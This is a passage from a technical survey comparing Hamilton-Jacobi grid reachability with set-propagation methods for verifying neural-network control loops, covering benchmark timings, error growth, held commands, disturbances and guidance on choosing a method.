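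Must-sets are harder to find. For the attitude controller, the best ones took around 90 minutes to compute and had a volume of about 0.0007, compared with 1 for the goal. BURNS, the only earlier tool for this task on nonlinear loops, found none for this controller or for a unicycle. On the easiest system, an oscillating cart called TORA, BURNS found larger sets than FABRIC but did not run a final check that they were valid.

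FABRIC combines the two directions, running most of the steps forward from the initial states and the last few backward from the target. The policy avoids an obstacle if the forward sets miss it and the last forward set also misses all the backward may-sets. The policy reaches the goal if the last forward set lies inside the backward must-set. The times below are for the largest network in each test.

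| System | Forward and backward steps | Forward analysis alone | Combined, avoid obstacle | Combined, reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

One forward analysis can answer both questions, while the combined method, FABRIC, needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast as the forward analysis for the unicycle but takes twice as long for attitude control. The unicycle result is surprising because FABRIC runs only three of the 50 steps backward. The forward program solves up to ten steps jointly, so the last few may take up much of its time.

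The forward method in this comparison also encodes the network and dynamics as mixed-integer programs, and faster forward tools exist. In the ARCH comparison, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took about 10 seconds or less for a unicycle with the same initial set and horizon. Those runs used a different controller, a different goal and continuous dynamics, so the times are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that a faster forward tool would save more time on this system than the three backward steps do.

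The unicycle's published data are also inconsistent, because the operating region allows speeds of at most 1 but the initial speed is about 1.5. This may be a misprint. But if the backward calculation used the printed limit, it left out the faster states, and the combined proof would not cover them.

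## Hamilton-Jacobi methods and set propagation compared

Akinwande and colleagues borrow two terms from fluid mechanics for these families of methods. A grid solver is *Eulerian* because it computes values at fixed points in the state space, while set propagation is *Lagrangian* because it follows a set of states as the system evolves.

| | Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | Set propagation |
|---|---|---|
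| Result | A value for every state in a region | A verdict on one initial or target set |
| Guarantee | Approaches the true tube as the cells shrink | Encloses every state the modelled loop can reach |
| Main source of error | Cell size and numerical dissipation | Loose bounds that build up over time and with the size of the set |
| Shape | Any shape several cells wide | Boxes, zonotopes or Taylor models, split where necessary |
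| State variables | Up to about 6 | Up to 72 forwards, up to 6 backwards |
| Access to the network | Its outputs at the grid points | Its weights |
| Disturbance | A minimum at each state and time | Extra width or extra factors at each step |
| Timing of the control | Continuous | Often held between readings |

### A map or a single verdict

Mapping safe starting states with a set-propagation tool requires covering the region with small initial sets. JuliaReach took 7.1 seconds for a unicycle whose initial positions fill a square 0.05 units wide. At that rate, an area of 5 by 5 units would take 10,000 runs and almost 20 hours, and would cover only the benchmark's narrow range of headings and speeds. Parallel hardware shortens this considerably. In one test, Shen and Chou's program DiffReach took 2.1 milliseconds for a whole initial set and 4.8 milliseconds when the same set was split into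 eight pieces.

The grid has the opposite problem. It covers the whole region even if the aircraft always starts from the same spot.

A grid solver can also compute the optimal tube, which shows the failures a better controller could avoid. Forward set propagation cannot show this because, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues point out, it verifies one closed loop and does not search for the largest safe set.

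### Reliable verdicts and growing errors

With set propagation, only the "safe" verdict is conclusive. With a grid it is the "unsafe" verdict that is easy to check. The gradient of the value function gives the worst disturbance at each moment, so an engineer can replay it in a simulation and see whether the system fails. A "safe" verdict has no such test, since it concerns every possible disturbance. (If the solver used boxes of commands, the replay has to use the real network, which may never issue the command that caused the alarm.)

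Errors also grow differently in the two methods. A monotone grid scheme computes new values only by averaging stored values and taking minima, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the stored values causes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the new ones. Each step adds its own error but does not amplify earlier errors.

Set propagation has a feedback loop. Suppose a tool encloses a smooth function between two parallel lines over an interval of width $w$, and the function's second derivative is at most $M$ in magnitude. The gap between the lines can be as large as

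$$\frac{M\,w^2}{8}.$$

A wider set gives looser bounds, which make the next set wider. The sets can still stay small if the control loop pulls trajectories together strongly enough. Otherwise they can blow up, as they did in many of DiffReach's longest quadrotor runs.

Halving $w$ cuts the gap to a quarter, but halving the range of each of $n$ state variables produces $2^n$ pieces. In Shen and Chou's test, splitting into eight pieces reduced the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced it to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

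This difference matters for the ARCH cart-pole, where the set-propagation tools seem to fail because of the 500 controller readings. The cart-pole has only four state variables, so it would fit on a grid, where repeated readings cause no feedback of this kind. A grid would be less convincing for the docking spacecraft, which also has four state variables. With 101 points from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ metres per second, each cell is 0.01 metres per second wide, which is more than the smallest initial safety margin of 0.007.

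A grid can miss small features, such as the rover's narrow obstacle or the tent in the scalar controller, but an enclosure cannot. Grids handle large, complicated shapes better, because they represent a tube with holes or separate branches as easily as a round one, whereas a single convex set must include the gaps.

### Dimension and access to the network

Wang, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit for grids at about six state variables. Their example, a car on a race track, has five and uses a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or 159 million. The grid has only 13 values for speed, so neighbouring speeds are at least 0.12 metres per second apart. They compute the best control instead of analyzing a fixed network, so they need no network evaluations. The taxiing aircraft's camera-based controller takes 23 milliseconds per grid point. At that rate, filling this grid would take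 about 42 days.

Forward set propagation can handle systems with many more state variables. Besides the swarm with 72, Shen and Chou analyze a ten-joint robot arm with 40. The calculation takes 0.05 seconds, but the box around the possible positions of the arm's tip measures 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 for 100,000 simulations. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces shrinks the box to 0.74 by 0.90 and takes 0.39 seconds. Even over a horizon of only one second, a fast calculation can leave considerable uncertainty about where the tip could be.

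Set propagation's advantage with many state variables does not carry over to backward sets. The largest examples from Rober and colleagues and from Akinwande and colleagues each have six state variables. An engineer who needs the unsafe starting states, and who has too many variables for a grid, gains little by switching to set propagation.

A grid solver needs only the controller's outputs, so it can analyze a table of precomputed commands, a program whose code is secret, or a camera-based controller with a simulator. Set propagation needs the network's weights, and for a camera-based controller it also needs a second network that generates the images. But to bound the commands over whole cells or under perception error, a grid solver needs the weights too, or at least a Lipschitz constant.

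### Disturbances

When a disturbance adds to the velocity, the minimum in the Hamiltonian has a formula, so a grid solver can handle the disturbance with almost no extra computation. In set propagation, a zonotope gains one factor per disturbance component at every step. After 100 steps with three components, it has 300 extra factors, and the tool has to merge most of them.

Set propagation handles an unknown constant, such as the mass of a vehicle's load, more easily than Hamilton-Jacobi methods do. It can represent the mass with one factor shared throughout the calculation, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi grid needs an extra dimension. Without that dimension, the adversary can change the mass from moment to moment, which usually makes the computed tube too large.

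### Continuous and held control

The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for a fixed policy assumes that the network updates its command continuously, but under a zero-order hold the command changes only every $T_s$ seconds. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (2023) warns that a controller that reaches its goal safely with continuous updates may not do so with held commands. The reverse can also happen, as it did with the ARCH pendulum controller. A tube computed for continuous control can therefore be too small or too large for the real controller.

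*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that a controller whose command is held between readings produces a unique trajectory as long as the controller is piecewise continuous. An argmax controller then needs no Filippov solutions, because its command cannot change between readings. The value function can still jump at the boundary between states with different commands, since two neighbouring states may receive different commands for a whole period.

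**The held command as an extra state.** Between readings, the command satisfies $\dot u=0$. Let $W_k(x)$ be the lowest value of $l$ from the $k$-th reading onwards, under the worst disturbance. For each possible command $u$, the solver works back over one period from $t_{k+1}$ to $t_k$:

$$\min\Big\{V_t+\min_d\nabla_xV\cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ l-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,u,t_{k+1})=W_{k+1}(x).$$

The starting data do not depend on $u$, because the network issues a new command at $t_{k+1}$. At $t_k$ the solver picks out the command that the network really gives:

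$$W_k(x)=V(x,\pi(x),t_k).$$

This introduces no approximation beyond the usual grid errors and interpolation between commands. The equation contains no derivative with respect to $u$, so the solver can handle one command at a time and needs little extra memory. A controller with five advisories requires five times as much computation. For the taxiing aircraft with 101 possible turn rates, the two-second calculation would take about three and a half minutes. Two such controls would multiply the computation by about 10,000.

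Without a disturbance, the extra state is unnecessary. The solver can simulate one period from each grid point with the command held at $\pi(x)$, record the lowest value of $l$, and interpolate $W_{k+1}$ at the end point.

The extra state requires far fewer computing resources in set propagation than on a grid. Shen and Chou also add the held command to the state and set its derivative to zero. Their method's memory use grows with the square of the number of variables, so adding three commands to a quadrotor with 12 state variables raises it by a factor of about 1.6. On a grid, three commands with 101 values each would multiply the work by about a million.

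The hold can be treated as a disturbance $e$, since the network acts on a slightly old state $x+e$. If the $i$-th state variable changes at a rate of at most $M_i$, then $|e_i|\le M_iT_s$. This is the same problem as bounded perception error, so the Hamiltonian is again the joint minimum over $e$ and $d$.

Every trajectory of the held controller corresponds to some error signal, so the tube given by the exact solution contains the true tube. This adds no dimensions to the calculation, but the adversary may choose any state within the bounds as the earlier sampled state, including states the system was never in.

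For the taxiing aircraft at 25 images per second, the old reading differs from the current state by at most 0.094 metres and 0.015 radians. A constant error of that size would push the aircraft about 0.6 metres off the centreline, which is tolerable on a runway that extends 10 metres to each side. At one image per second, the same calculation gives 15 metres, which is beyond the runway's edge, so the method could prove little. In a linear approximation, however, the aircraft still returns to the centreline at this rate, and its deviations shrink by about 23 per cent with each reading.

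*Reach-Avoid Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility via Input Constrained Backstepping* (2026) bounds the drift with Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about exponential growth. Without a disturbance, a usual form of the bound is

$$|x(t)-x(t_k)|\ \le\ \frac{e^{L_xT_s}-1}{L_x}\,|f(x(t_k),u)|,$$

where $L_x$ bounds how strongly the velocity depends on the state when the command is fixed. For the aircraft's offset and heading, the right side vanishes as it settles on the centreline, so the adversary has less freedom where the aircraft spends most of its time. But with $L_x=5$, the factor in front is 0.044 seconds for a hold of 0.04 seconds and 29 seconds for a hold of one second. The bound therefore helps with short holds only. The paper uses it to prove that fast enough sampling preserves a reach-avoid guarantee.

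Set propagation with a zero-order hold needs neither approximation, because it works one control period at a time. This does not apply to purely discrete-time verifiers, including those of Rober and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues, which check the state only at each time step. Wang, Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to consider safety between samples as well.

### Direct comparisons on one neural loop

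Lin and colleagues' test of RoVer-CoRe against NNV 2.0 appears to be the only published comparison of Hamilton-Jacobi methods and set propagation on the same neural control loop. NNV's tube was up to 3.17 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's, or about four times as large if the obstacle itself is excluded. They conclude that set propagation is often too conservative to certify a safe system, and that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this because it is designed to compute the exact tube.

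The size of the gap supports them, and grid error is unlikely to explain it. Moving the boundary of RoVer-CoRe's tube outward everywhere by 0.2 metres, the maximum width of a grid cell, would enlarge the tube by roughly a fifth at 2.5 seconds, and NNV's tube would still be more than two and a half times as large.

The test is hard for NNV, however. After every step, the program replaces the computed set with the smallest box around it, which discards the relations between state variables that zonotopes and Taylor models are meant to keep. The calculation also starts from the whole obstacle, which is 2 metres across, at every heading. Lin and colleagues split the headings into 100 slices but did not split the positions. The rectangular shape of NNV's tubes suggests that it encloses the round obstacle in a square. If so, the corners alone add 5.4 of the 31 units by which its tube exceeds the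 obstacle after half a second. A tool that keeps the relations between variables and also splits positions might do much better.

Running the dynamics in reverse, as Lin and colleagues did for NNV, is exact for continuous control. It fails when the controller holds each command for a period, because the command depends on the state at the start of the period, which a backward calculation has not reached. A verifier then has to search for earlier states at which the controller would issue the command that leads to the later state, as the backprojection methods do.

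The best reply to Lin and colleagues is that a smaller tube helps only if it contains all the unsafe states. NNV's method is designed to guarantee this, unlike RoVer-CoRe's grid solution. An engineer who has to prove safety to a regulator may prefer a bound four times too large if the intended starting states lie outside it.

### Combining the methods

RoVer-CoRe is a hybrid that uses bound propagation for the network and a grid for the motion. In pure set propagation, loose bounds on the network enlarge later input boxes. This cannot happen in RoVer-CoRe because its input boxes do not depend on the computed tube.

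One can also divide the horizon between the two methods, as FABRIC does with two set-based methods. A forward tool would enclose the states after the first few seconds, and a grid would supply the tube for the rest. This keeps the enclosures small and the forward calculation short, but grid error can affect the verdict, and the grid still limits the number of state variables.

A set-propagation tool can also verify a candidate safe set obtained from a grid solution. Once the tube has stopped growing with the horizon, the engineer takes the states whose computed value exceeds a small margin and divides them into boxes. The tool then checks whether every box leads back into the same set after one control period without touching the failure set on the way. If so, the set is safe for all time, however inaccurate the grid solution was. Yang and colleagues prove their value networks valid in a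 similar way. Each proof covers only one period, so errors do not accumulate over many periods.

For low-dimensional systems, the calculation can run during operation. Weekly and Bayen designed their solver to recompute the whole tube on board when the dynamics or the disturbance changes. A fixed network suits this well. If the wind gets stronger and nothing else changes, the stored commands remain valid, and the solver repeats the calculation with a larger disturbance.

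### Choosing a method

Wang, Cohen and colleagues recommend numerical Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for systems with a known model and few state variables, as the closest approximation to the largest safe set. With a fixed network, the method is most useful when the starting state is unknown, when disturbances matter, or when the engineer wants to see where and why the controller fails. It is also the practical choice for a camera-based controller when there is a simulator but no trustworthy image generator. Before relying on the result, the engineer should refine the grid, keep a margin around the tube and simulate from some states just outside it.

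Set propagation is the better choice if the starting states fill a small box and the goal is to prove that every trajectory from them is safe. It handles held commands directly, and the grids used by Hamilton-Jacobi methods are rarely feasible above six state variables. It works best over short horizons and with controllers that bring trajectories closer together. If a proof fails, retraining the controller on sets of states may help more than splitting the initial set, as it did for the ARCH navigation controller.

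The backward methods of Rober and colleagues and of Akinwande and colleagues are a compromise between Hamilton-Jacobi methods and set propagation when the model is discrete-time with up to six state variables and the target set is small.

If the system has few enough variables, using both Hamilton-Jacobi methods and set propagation is often worthwhile. A grid calculation that takes a few seconds shows which initial boxes have a comfortable margin. The engineer can then run the verifier on those boxes and look for real failures in the rest.
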